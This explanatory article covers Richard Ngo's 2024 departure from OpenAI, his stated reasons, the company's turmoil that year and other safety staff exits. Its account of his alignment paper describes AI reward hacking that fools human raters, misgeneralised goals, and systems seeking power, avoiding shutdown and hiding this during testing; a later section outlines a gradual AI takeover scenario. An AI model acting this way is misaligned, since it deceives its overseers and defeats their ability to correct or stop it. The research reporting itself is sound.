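# Richard Ngo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 and his stated reasons

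## What did Richard Ngo do at OpenAI, and what had happened there before he left?

Richard Ngo researches where artificial intelligence is heading, how it could go wrong and how people might govern it. On 13 November 2024 he announced he was leaving OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, after about three years. He gave his colleagues no single cause for leaving, but wrote that unanswered questions about the previous twelve months had made it harder for him to trust that his work there would benefit the world.

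OpenAI's founding charter, as Fortune (2024) summarised it, commits the company to developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a way that "benefits all of humanity". AGI means AI able to do most of the intellectual work people can do. Some researchers fear that such systems could escape human control, and they consider this an existential risk, meaning it could lead to human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Ngo worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and on AI governance, which covers the rules, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use AI.

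### An in-house futurist

Ngo grew up in Vietnam and New Zealand. He completed an undergraduate degree in computer science and philosophy at Oxford, then a master's in machine learning at Cambridge. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, then hired him as a research engineer on its AGI safety team. There he worked on early forms of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with Jan Leike, who later led alignment work at OpenAI. In RLHF, people rate an AI system's behaviour, and training pushes the system towards behaviour they rate highly. At the time, this work mostly involved simulated robots hopping around simple environments.

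After DeepMind, Ngo began a PhD in the philosophy of machine learning at Cambridge, comparing the development of AI with the evolution of human intelligence. In a 2026 interview for the podcast Manifold, he told the physicist Steve Hsu that he made this move because people at DeepMind were more confused than he had expected about basic questions, such as what AGI means and what the arguments about existential risk rest on. He left the PhD after a year, in 2021, to join OpenAI.

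Ngo's role at OpenAI was unusual. By his account, Sam Altman, the chief executive, contacted him on Facebook. Altman had employed a futurist before, and Ngo doubts that the role would have existed without Altman's personal interest in it. The two met fairly regularly. Ngo had wide freedom to choose his questions and felt little of the usual pressure to produce a particular kind of research. This is his own recollection from some years later, but if it is accurate, he had spent years in direct conversation with Altman before resigning in 2024 and knew the company's leadership first-hand.

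Ngo was officially on OpenAI's governance team. In a late 2022 interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said the team studied how AI safety standards could be enforced if several countries agreed on them. It looked at which properties of a large model or a training run an inspector could verify automatically, and what an inspector could check on the chips. Ngo saw some hope in concentrating on the very largest training runs, because they cost so much that they are hard to hide. But he also saw a weakness in this approach, since better algorithms and cheaper chips keep lowering the cost of a model with any given ability.

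Ngo spent only part of his time on governance. Daniel Filan (2022), in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, introduced him as a researcher on governance and forecasting who had also designed a widely known course, AGI Safety Fundamentals. Ngo also worked on the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave (OpenAI, *Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024), and on threat modelling, which means working out how AI could lead to disaster. Most specialists divide these threats into misuse (people use AI to do harm) and misalignment (the AI does harm of its own accord). Ngo (2024) proposed dropping this distinction in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his OpenAI research.

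His manager was Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*.

### The argument that AGI could go wrong

Ngo's main paper from these years, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022), examines whether an old worry about AI alignment still applies given how engineers actually train AI. Earlier writers had mostly argued in the abstract, but this paper assumes that developers will reach AGI by the familiar method of training a large neural network on huge amounts of data and then fine-tuning it with RLHF. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann expect problems to build up in three steps.

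Human raters can reward only what looks good to them. In one experiment, researchers used human feedback to train a system to grab a ball with a claw. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be holding the ball, and the raters gave it high marks. Researchers call this reward hacking. It becomes much harder to catch once a system has good information about its own situation, including how its supervisors will react and what they can check. Such a system could behave well almost everywhere and exploit rating errors only where nobody would notice. Punishing the cases that supervisors catch may then just teach it subtler exploits. In a later revision of the paper, Ngo and his co-authors reported that a version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about matters such as its own architecture and training.

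The paper then discusses goals, using an earlier experiment that rewarded a system for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the experimenters reversed the proportions, the system went on skilfully collecting keys it had no use for. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one in training but not afterwards, and making such a system better at planning would only make it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

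Finally, a system with a broad goal can usually get further towards it with more resources, and can't get far if someone switches it off. So a capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to seek power by acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, and to hide this for as long as people were still testing and correcting it.

The argument depends most on its middle step, which had the least evidence. Ngo and his colleagues treat it as an open question how far existing networks without a built-in planning component plan towards goals. Ngo told Wiblin he was unsure whether the programs that play StarCraft were planning or using a large stock of learned rules of thumb. He and his colleagues argue ahead of the evidence because, they say, new abilities can appear with little warning, and waiting for a clear demonstration could mean waiting until the harm has begun. Anyone who accepts the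 argument has to treat good behaviour in testing as weak evidence of safety, which leaves a great deal to the judgement of the people who run the companies.

### Grading AGI by the clock

The other idea, from *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023), is a sliding scale for forecasting AGI, whose arrival people often debate as if it were a single event. An AI system is a "*t*-AGI" if, on most intellectual tasks, it beats most human experts who are given a length of time *t* to do the task.

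A one-second AGI would have to beat people at recognising objects or answering trivia. A one-hour AGI would have to beat them at sitting exams, writing short articles, diagnosing patients and giving legal opinions. The one-month tasks include founding a startup and making new scientific discoveries, and the one-year tasks include practically everything, since people can nearly always break longer projects into parts. Ngo extends the scale to groups by writing (*t*, *n*)-AGI for a system that beats any *n* people working together for time *t*. He typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (one year, eight billion)-AGI, which could outdo all of humanity working together for a year.

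Ngo measured AI systems by the length of the tasks they could do rather than the difficulty, mainly because staying coherent over a long task is hard, even for people, and because training on long tasks takes more computing power and real-world time. In 2023 he judged the best systems to be one-second AGIs, close to becoming one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from becoming one-hour AGIs. He also thought it more likely than not that by the end of 2025 neural networks would design, code and distribute whole apps on their own, though not the most complex ones.

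One reader objected that a task's length is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. Summarising a 10,000-page book and inventing a new type of laser sensor might each take a person a month, but AI could become capable of the summary far sooner. Ngo conceded that AI would not master all month-long tasks at once, but thought it would master them closer together than people expected. He guessed roughly that *t* would grow tenfold every year and a half, which put coherent work over several days six or seven years away. Another commenter expected the growth to accelerate as AI took over parts of AI research, and that forecast has proved more accurate. Ngo's scale has lasted, and in March 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, linked to his post when it published its own measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete.

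### November 2023 to November 2024

Ngo has never listed which events he meant by "the last twelve months", so the company's history over that year is context for his words, not a list of his grievances. OpenAI's board fired Altman almost exactly a year before Ngo's announcement, to within four days.

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023. OpenAI had begun as a non-profit in 2015, and the non-profit's board stayed in charge when the company restructured in 2019 to raise capital. Most of the directors were independent and held no shares. The board wrote in its announcement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples (OpenAI, 2023). It later emerged that Altman had berated one of the directors, Helen Toner, for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticised the company (Fortune, 2024).

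The board had the formal power to fire Altman, but he returned in less than a week. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter demanding his return, and Brundage was among the first to sign, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, reversed his position under the pressure.

In mid-May 2024 Sutskever and Leike, who led the Superalignment team, both left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The company had set it up in July 2023 to work out within four years how to align AI much smarter than people, and had promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Obsolete cites later reporting by Fortune that the team never received it, and a member of the team told TechCrunch that the company had often refused requests for even a fraction. The promise was less demanding than it sounded,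 because it covered a fixed amount, to be used over four years, while OpenAI kept buying more computing power. OpenAI turned down requests and then closed the team after ten months, so it is hard to defend the company on the grounds that the deadline was still three years away.

Within days Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign contracts that included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced the core of Piper's account. The promise lasted for life, and signers would break it even by admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), which was likely worth millions of dollars. Obsolete dates the practice to 2019 at the latest. The contracts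 came to light because Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign and talked to Piper. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed.

Altman apologised on 18 May. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. On 22 May Vox published leaked documents which, Gizmodo reported, showed that Altman and other executives had signed papers containing such terms. The signatures made his claim harder to believe, though he may not have read what he signed. Also on 22 May, Altman and other executives took questions from staff about the contracts, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

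Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It removed the non-disparagement wording from those papers and released past staff from their promise not to disparage the company, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had made the same promise in return. Some people may therefore have remained bound. Ngo left almost six months later, under the new terms.

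Ngo told Hsu that some colleagues at OpenAI said such contracts were reasonably normal for a hedge fund, and others answered that the company was not trying to be a hedge fund and meant to hold itself to very high standards.

In July, OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, its head of preparedness, to a job on AI reasoning, according to a CNBC report that NBC DFW carried. Madry's team had tracked and evaluated catastrophic risks from the company's most advanced models. Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune that by his estimate, nearly half of the staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by late August.

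In the autumn OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. Obsolete described reports that the company could keep the money only if it became a for-profit public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The plan raised doubts about whether the non-profit board would keep the power it had used to fire Altman a year earlier. OpenAI completed the restructuring after Ngo had left. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has a committee that oversees safety across the whole organisation, including its business, OpenAI Group PBC.

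The last change was the closest to Ngo's own work. On 23 October 2024 Brundage announced that he was leaving. He explained in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he mainly wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team he had led, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Its economists moved to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the rest of its staff to various other teams. Some of its projects went to Joshua Achiam, who was building a new group called Mission Alignment. Ngo told Hsu that Achiam has since become Altman's futurist. Ngo announced his own departure three weeks after Brundage did.

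## What reasons did Ngo give, then and later?

Ngo announced his resignation, effective that Friday, on OpenAI's internal Slack on Wednesday 13 November 2024, and shared a screenshot of the message on X. He told readers on X to take it more literally than most such messages, because he had tried to write only things he straightforwardly believed. Its small qualifications therefore matter, though he did not promise that it was complete.

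### The message of November 2024

Ngo first explained why he was leaving in November. He had worked under Brundage for all three of his years at OpenAI, and the aftermath of Brundage's exit felt like a natural moment to go too. For the decision itself, he wrote that there was "no single main driver", according to the text quoted by the trade news site Data Center Dynamics.

Ngo wrote that he still had many "unanswered questions" about what had happened over the previous year, and that they had weakened his trust that his work at OpenAI would do the world good in the long term. He did not explicitly accuse anyone. Forecasting changes little by itself and does good if the people running the company use it well, so doubts about what they had done, and why, would lead to doubts about whether his forecasting was worth doing.

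Ngo also felt drawn to develop his ideas more publicly and with a wider range of collaborators. He could have left for that reason even in a quiet year, and Brundage had given a similar reason for leaving. Ngo planned to spend the next few months on mostly independent research in AI governance and theoretical alignment, and was not immediately looking for another job. Transformer quoted him as saying he had "really enjoyed" his time at OpenAI "despite all the ups and downs".

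The rest of the message was mostly about the company's mission, which he described as making AGI go well. He wanted newer colleagues to understand how wildly ambitious that mission had been when OpenAI first set it. He wrote that the "making AGI" part now seemed well on track, but that he and others had gradually realised that the "go well" part, especially preventing existential risks, was much harder to help with "in a robustly positive way".

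A contribution is robustly positive if it still does good when some of your guesses about the future turn out wrong. A lot of safety work doesn't meet that standard. Suppose a researcher makes a model follow instructions more reliably. It causes fewer accidents, but it is also easier to sell, and the sales pay for a stronger model that nobody yet knows how to control. Whether the researcher has helped depends on how quickly the stronger model arrives and what people learn in the meantime.

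Ngo said the difficulty arose because planning strategy for the future is inherently hard, and because the scale of what AGI might bring easily amplifies people's "biases, rationalizations, and tribalism", his own included. These problems make each other worse, since a clever person facing this much uncertainty can find a respectable argument for almost any course of action, and someone who believes the fate of the world is at stake badly wants to find one. Ngo would have faced both problems at any AI company, but his unanswered questions were about OpenAI over a single year.

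He closed by telling his colleagues that he expected the stakes to keep rising. He hoped they would handle their part, and OpenAI's, with integrity, thoughtfulness and clarity about "when and how decisions actually serve the mission". He evidently thought staff could not simply assume that the company's decisions served its mission, though calling this an accusation would be a stretch, given his advice about reading him literally.

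### Distrust of leaders and objections to policy

Readers later discussed what Ngo had meant in the comments under an essay on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers post. *Ten people on the inside* (2025), by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asks what just ten employees worried about misalignment could achieve at a careless AI company with little money or influence. If so few people might make a difference, their reasons for leaving matter. One reader remarked that neither Brundage nor Ngo had given safety policies as a reason for resigning, but another read Ngo's message very differently. Someone writing in the first person about leaving OpenAI, very probably Ngo himself, then answered them.

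The commenter treated "OpenAI leadership being untrustworthy" and "OpenAI having bad safety policies" as separate complaints, and only the first had been a significant factor in leaving.

One reason Ngo gave was sympathy for OpenAI's position, since he thought it was very hard to know which safety policies an AI company should adopt at the time. He considered many of the policies that safety advocates had pushed for, including his own past proposals, to be mostly "kayfabe", a professional wrestling term for a performance that everyone involved presents as real. Such policies might show that a company was willing to make sacrifices for safety, but they did little to make its systems safer. He did want OpenAI to do a few things immediately, above all improve its security. But if he had been leaving over security, he would first have tried harder to find out what protections OpenAI had and raised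 specific objections internally, which he had not done.

That is decent evidence because it concerns conduct before the resignation, not only a later memory of motives. But the commenter conceded that you could reasonably count "don't make employees sign non-disparagement agreements" as a safety policy, though it seemed more a matter of how a company governs itself. On that broader definition, a safety policy may have played a part.

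The distinction matters in practice because a company can answer an objection to a policy by changing it, but a new policy helps much less if the complaint is that the company's leaders are untrustworthy. The same leaders will announce the new policy and decide whether to follow it.

If the comment is Ngo's, it fits the 2024 message but is harsher. In November 2024 he had questions about events and doubts about the value of his work but blamed nobody, whereas the comment contains a judgement about the people in charge. He may have reached that judgement after resigning, but calling it "a significant factor in me leaving" suggests he already held it and left it out of a farewell to colleagues who still worked for those people.

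### The earnest Altman and the Machiavellian one

By 2026 Ngo was discussing Altman by name. In the Manifold interview, released on 9 April that year as *Dreamers and Doomers*, Hsu defended Altman as a fairly straight talker. Hsu had known Altman for years and had once taken investment from him. Ngo replied that Altman has "a very earnest mode" and "a Machiavellian mode", and is so good at both that people who have met the first are surprised, sometimes shocked, by the second. He added that he was not hinting at private information, and that anyone could see the pattern in OpenAI's public dramas.

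Hsu, who has run companies and served as a senior university administrator, answered that even a leader with purely altruistic goals sometimes has to operate that way. Ngo thought this was somewhat true and said he had struggled with what standard to apply. His colleagues had argued about the same thing after the non-disparagement scandal, when some compared OpenAI with a hedge fund. Ngo thought the standard should rise with the power a person is trying to gain. People can reasonably hold the head of an AGI company to a far higher standard than an ordinary chief executive if he believes he is about to gain an extreme amount of power. A better comparison might be with wartime generals or political leaders, who knowingly take on responsibility for very many lives.

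Ngo suspected that fewer and fewer people thought talk of AGI was salesmanship that the executives did not believe themselves, though many would still raise that objection. It is an awkward defense of Altman, since it clears him of seeking enormous power by supposing that he has misled everyone about his goals.

A few months later, Ngo (2026) went further in *What just happened?*, a long essay on how safety researchers helped to speed up AI. He described an argument that Altman had made to him in person in 2022 or 2023 about a "compute overhang", a large stock of computer chips that AI developers do not yet know how to use fully. If algorithms lag while chips accumulate, one breakthrough could suddenly run on all of them, and AI could leap ahead before anyone had time to adjust. Altman therefore argued that it was safer to improve algorithms quickly, before the stock grew.

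Ngo then heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build new chip factories. These would produce more chips, which someone worried about an overhang should not want. Ngo wrote that he did not fully grasp until then that Altman "had been lying about his motivations", and that he had been avoiding the possibility that he could no longer take Altman's claims at face value.

The contradiction does not prove that Altman lied. He could have changed his mind between the conversation and the factories, or decided that others would make the chips anyway. Ngo does not say when he heard about the factories, so it is unclear whether he had them in mind in November 2024.

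He also tried to explain why so many people turn against Altman on what looks to outsiders like thin evidence. According to Ngo, Altman's voice and body language signal great sincerity, and he does enough out of plain nerdy enthusiasm that people explain away the discrepancies. Ngo calls this an "earnestness field", after the "reality distortion field" attributed to Steve Jobs. When people see Altman lie while looking that sincere, even about something trivial, their trust in him collapses in a way that is hard to convey to anyone who wasn't there. This is plausible, but it means that part of the case against Altman, and part of Ngo's reason for leaving, rests on impressions that outsiders can't check.

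Ngo also criticised himself. In *What just happened?*, he wrote that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he had joined OpenAI. He found that he had once strongly downvoted a forum post on the safety community's reluctance to criticise AGI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, and was horrified by how sycophantic he had been. These are specific examples of what he had told his colleagues in 2024, that he was not immune to bias and rationalisation, which a reader could easily have taken for politeness.

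In the same essay, he says he gives less weight to people's stated motives than his community usually does. By that standard, his own 2024 account deserves less weight, and so do his later accounts, which he wrote after settling on a theory of what had gone wrong in the whole field.

### Each lab more careful, and faster

Ngo's later remarks also expand on the part of his message about contributing in a robustly positive way. In the Manifold interview, he told one of Hsu's co-interviewers that the leading AI companies form a sequence from DeepMind to OpenAI to Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded. Each took AGI more seriously than the one before and claimed to care more about safety. He said these claims were true in measurable ways, since OpenAI put more effort per head into safety than DeepMind, and Anthropic more than OpenAI. But he described "a rough trap": a company that takes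 AGI seriously is also much better at building it, so each new lab pushed the technology forward faster despite its concern about safety.

He gave no figures, and three companies are a small sample. The later founders could also build on what the earlier labs had discovered, so they would probably have moved faster whatever they believed about safety. He gives stronger evidence in *What just happened?*, where he follows particular projects.

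In 2021, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman was working on WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet. Ngo remembers him presenting it as alignment work, arguing that a model able to look things up would be more honest. That attracted several researchers who cared about alignment. But WebGPT was also the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which a member of the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's launch then drew many billions of dollars into AI.

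DeepMind had paid relatively little attention to language models until Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, arrived from OpenAI and helped start its first large one in 2020. Irving then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. DeepMind presented Sparrow as an improvement in alignment, and Ngo considers it important to the development of Gemini, the company's main commercial model. In its first paper, Anthropic described training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless as a way to "tackle alignment directly". Ngo objects that Anthropic had to build the assistant first to have something to align.

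All three companies relied on RLHF, the training method Ngo had worked on at DeepMind. Paul Christiano, one of its main developers at OpenAI, has argued that it mattered little to ChatGPT's success, because training the model to imitate good conversations would have worked about as well. Ngo disagrees, citing an OpenAI result in which human raters preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of a much larger model that had learned only by imitation. The first had 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and the second had 175 billion. Beth Barnes, another researcher, pointed out that this probably overstates the benefit of RLHF, because developers had trained the smaller model to please that kind of rater. Ngo found her point plausible but thought it changed little.

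Ngo does not claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He wrote that judging this would take large-scale reasoning about consequences that he can't do reliably. He is more confident that people who tend to bring about the opposite of what they say they want, a process he calls "pessimization", should not have great power. These views are close to what he wrote in 2024, when he said that strategy was inherently difficult and that AGI distorted people's judgement. The main change is that in 2026 he named the people and the projects.

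The two main strands of the message are connected. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, Ngo wrote that he had long accepted in the abstract that the safety movement might have done great damage by helping to bring the AGI labs into being, but had carried on much as before. He "only snapped out of complacency" when he saw some of OpenAI's drama at first hand. Elsewhere on the forum, he mentions having watched the board's attempt to remove Altman close up. The events at OpenAI made him doubt the company and also helped convince him that well-meant safety work really could backfire.

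### How a warning about bioweapons can backfire

Ngo gave Hsu an example of how this can happen with an argument as well as with a technology. People in AI safety wanted to explain their fears to officials and others who found talk of machines taking over far-fetched. They settled on biological weapons as the easiest risk to understand, since anyone can picture a terrorist asking an AI system how to make a deadly virus.

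Acting on this warning could make it easier for an AI system to seize control, which was the safety researchers' original concern. If the danger comes from how many people can use powerful AI, the obvious response is to put it in fewer hands, or in Ngo's phrase, to "consolidate power". A government might license two or three companies, forbid everyone else to train large models, and have a security agency oversee the licensed companies. An AI system trying to seize control would then need to capture only one institution, instead of having to outwit or win over many separate ones.

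Another of Hsu's co-interviewers asked Ngo for the most plausible disaster he could think of, and he described a takeover that works in a similar way. In his scenario, bitter political conflict inside the United States or China leads people to hand more and more government work to AI systems. The systems gradually gain control of most important policies, perhaps without any single moment at which humans lose it.

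The two aims do not have to conflict. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests, and governments can stockpile vaccines, without concentrating control of AI. Concentration may even help prevent a takeover in some respects, because a developer with no rivals has less reason to cut corners. Ngo said only that the right measures might "in many cases" be opposites, and he did not estimate how many.

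Ngo had this worry before he left OpenAI. In a 2024 talk, which he published as *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025), he listed ways the safety movement might do harm. He said that centralising power over AI could create the conditions for an AI takeover, and that blocking the open release of models could hold back research into how they work. He told the audience to take his more provocative claims about 80% as strongly as he stated them.

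Ngo told Hsu he had concluded that people worried about AI should mostly say what they believe and let the few who will take them seriously do so. Others may ridicule and dismiss them, but he thinks this does less harm than people expect. He gave Sam Altman as one example of someone who was laughed at for talking about AGI and later vindicated.

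## How was the departure read, and how does it compare with others?

Most commentators saw Ngo's resignation as one more in a series of departures. Transformer called it "particularly symbolic" because Ngo was an influential figure in AI safety and had worked in the field since 2018, well before it became popular. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, had announced her resignation the week before. Brundage had resigned in October, when Obsolete described him as one of the last of OpenAI's old guard of safety and governance staff.

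Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, said that a week earlier he would have named Ngo as the person left at OpenAI who would speak up prominently about the risk of AI killing everyone. He praised Ngo's courage but worried that nobody would remain to argue for safety internally. He also took the exit as a sign that senior people once willing to work at OpenAI were deciding, one by one, that they couldn't continue or couldn't make enough progress there. Ngo's message only partly supports this reading. He doubted that his work there did good, but he also wanted to work more publicly and with more people, and he didn't say that anyone had obstructed him.

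Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, picked up on Ngo's remark that he had tried to say only things he straightforwardly believed. Yudkowsky hoped Ngo would one day be "free to say all the things you straightforwardly believe". Ngo's message could be truthful and still omit the most damaging part, but Yudkowsky didn't say what he thought was holding Ngo back. OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement terms for most people six months earlier, so tact or confidentiality seems a more likely explanation than a ban on criticism. Ngo's blunter remarks about Altman in 2026 suggest he had more to say, though he may have formed some of those views after he left.

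OpenAI appears not to have commented publicly on the resignation, and neither Transformer nor Data Center Dynamics carried a response from the company.

Data Center Dynamics quoted Ngo alongside its own remark that Altman had been turning a non-profit research group into a closed, for-profit business. Ngo did not make that accusation in his message.

Transformer left out the words "in a robustly positive way" when it quoted Ngo's sentence about the difficulty of contributing. His point was that it's hard to be confident a contribution will help, but the shortened version makes it sound as though he found it hard to contribute at all.

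### What the others said

Several other people who left in 2024 also made public statements, and their reasons varied a lot.

| Who | Left | Stated reason | Target of any criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly | OpenAI's leaders |
| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | No complaint; confident in OpenAI | None |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Safety came behind products; too little computing power | OpenAI's leaders |
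| Miles Brundage | October 2024 | Independence and freedom to publish | Limits of working in industry |
| Richard Ngo | November 2024 | Unanswered questions; wish to work more publicly | No one by name |
| Rosie Campbell | Late 2024 | No place left for her kind of work | Changes at OpenAI |
| Steven Adler | Late 2024 | Fear of a race to build AGI | All the leading labs |

Leike was the bluntest. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*, quote him as writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wrote that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities, "until we reached a breaking point". His complaint about computing power fits reports that OpenAI refused his team's requests for it. A company could address much of this by changing its priorities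 and budget, but those changes would do less to satisfy someone who distrusted its leaders.

Kokotajlo did distrust OpenAI's leaders. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that his worries began before the board fired Altman, but that the loss of three safety-minded directors afterwards had "sort of sealed the deal". He felt that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had been "consolidating power" since then, though he admitted he couldn't see what was happening behind the scenes. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was fit to publish. His account is the closest of these to what Ngo has said since leaving. Both men worked on governance, lost trust in the people in charge, and relied partly on impressions that outsiders can't check.

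Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman six months earlier, said on leaving that he was confident the company's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial", Goldman and Kahn reported. He may have meant it, but he wrote it days before the public learned that departing employees could lose their equity for criticising the company. A departing employee's polite goodbye was therefore weak evidence of what they thought at that time.

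Brundage was critical without accusing anyone. He thought it reasonable for a company to review what its researchers publish, and had helped write OpenAI's rules on it, but the constraints had become too much for him. He also wanted to be less biased and to be seen as less biased. He felt he had finished much of the job, having already told the executives and the board where he saw gaps. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

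Campbell had worked closely with Brundage on policy, including tests for dangerous abilities in AI models and whether AI could be sentient. She told her colleagues that with Brundage gone and his team disbanded, she couldn't see a place to continue that work. She was also unsettled by some of the past year's changes and by the loss of so many people who had shaped the company's culture, and she reminded those who stayed that the mission was not simply to "build AGI". Like Ngo, she expressed worries about that period but gave few specifics.

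These similarities arose partly because Brundage, Ngo and Campbell had worked together. Ngo and Campbell both cited Brundage's exit as part of their reason for leaving, so the three resignations are not independent judgments of OpenAI. They may still have been right, since colleagues who talk every day can notice the same real problem, but such colleagues can also persuade each other to leave.

Adler had led safety work on product launches and on longer-term AI systems. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble" and said that no lab had a solution to alignment. He thought that even a lab that sincerely wanted to be careful would face rivals willing to cut corners, and that this pushed everyone to go faster. If that is the main problem, replacing OpenAI's leaders would change little, and regulation that binds every lab would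 do much more. Ngo's complaint about untrustworthy leaders suggests that OpenAI itself needs to change, although his later description of each new lab speeding up the others is close to Adler's view.

### How many left, and was it unusual?

Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the long-term safety staff had left by August 2024. He told Goldman that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. He thought the others had left without coordinating: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up."

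Kokotajlo's figures imply about 14 departures. Goldman lists eight names besides Sutskever and Leike, and adding Kokotajlo brings the total to 11, so the estimate is at least plausible. But it was one former employee's count, made four months after he left, and it depends on whom he considered AGI safety staff. It tracked an existing group, so it excludes anyone OpenAI hired to replace those who left. Some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work, and OpenAI also employed people to work on the safety of its current models. Kokotajlo said he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons. A spokesperson told Goldman that OpenAI was proud of its safety record, but the quoted statement gave no competing figure. Kokotajlo made his count before Brundage, Ngo, Campbell and Adler left.

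Ngo's departure may have been ordinary turnover rather than a judgement about the company, since many people were leaving OpenAI anyway. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, left in September 2024 along with Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, and none of them worked mainly on safety. Data Center Dynamics pointed out that OpenAI's total staff was also growing fast. Rival labs were competing hard for researchers. John Schulman, a co-founder who worked on alignment, went to Anthropic. Zoph joined Murati's new company, Thinking Machines, and Fortune (2026) later reported that he and other staff were moving back to OpenAI.

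Settling the question would require knowing how quickly OpenAI's other researchers left over the same months, which OpenAI doesn't seem to have published. Losing nearly half of a group in well under a year is a lot, but a group of 30 is small, and one resignation can prompt others. Better offers may explain some exits, but they are a much weaker explanation for those of Ngo, who wasn't looking for another job, and Brundage, who planned to start or join a non-profit.

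According to Goldman, the prominent researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought safety researchers exaggerated the danger to humanity and distracted people from better uses of AI. If the three were right, OpenAI could lose safety staff without becoming much more dangerous.

The same ambiguity returned in August 2026, when OpenAI's heads of safety and ethics and its chief futurist announced their departures in the same week as Brad Lightcap, a former chief operating officer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributed the company's recent personnel changes mainly to strategy. A source told Axios that Brockman was building a leadership team to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. The Next Web described the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, as one of several senior safety figures who had left OpenAI or been moved out of their jobs in reorganisations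 over two years. Both accounts could be right, since Leike had complained about much the same kind of sales-driven strategy.

### Should worried employees stay?

Mowshowitz's fear that nobody worried about AI would be left at OpenAI assumes that such people can do some good there. Shlegeris argues that they can, using the example of ten worried employees at a careless company. An outsider can invent a better way to monitor a model, but someone with access to the model has to implement it.

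In the online discussion *Does this imply that fewer safety people should quit leading labs*, Shlegeris said he usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, though it depends on their skills. He made an exception for Anthropic, where he expected many other people to implement reasonable safety techniques anyway. By this argument, each safety employee matters more when there are fewer of them, so each resignation makes it more important for the others to stay.

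Someone who leaves also gives up inside information, though perhaps less than you would expect. In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck and Anders compare working at a leading AI company with having a crystal ball that shows everything you would otherwise know months later. Their median guess is that the job is worth two and a half months of foresight. A few months' warning matters more when the technology is moving quickly.

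Several people who left didn't want everyone to follow them. Brundage wrote that most people offered a job at OpenAI should probably take it, partly because regulation left so many decisions to the people at the company. Leike told his former colleagues that he was counting on them to change OpenAI's culture.

The case for leaving starts with doubts about how much ten people could do. In *Some reasons why the "ten people on the inside"*, another discussion of Shlegeris's scenario, a commenter citing experience at Google argued that almost every useful safety measure makes somebody's work harder, if only because you have to bother them for information. Information flows badly in a fast-moving company of more than a thousand people, so a measure that looks easy may need the cooperation of dozens of busy colleagues who have no particular reason to help.

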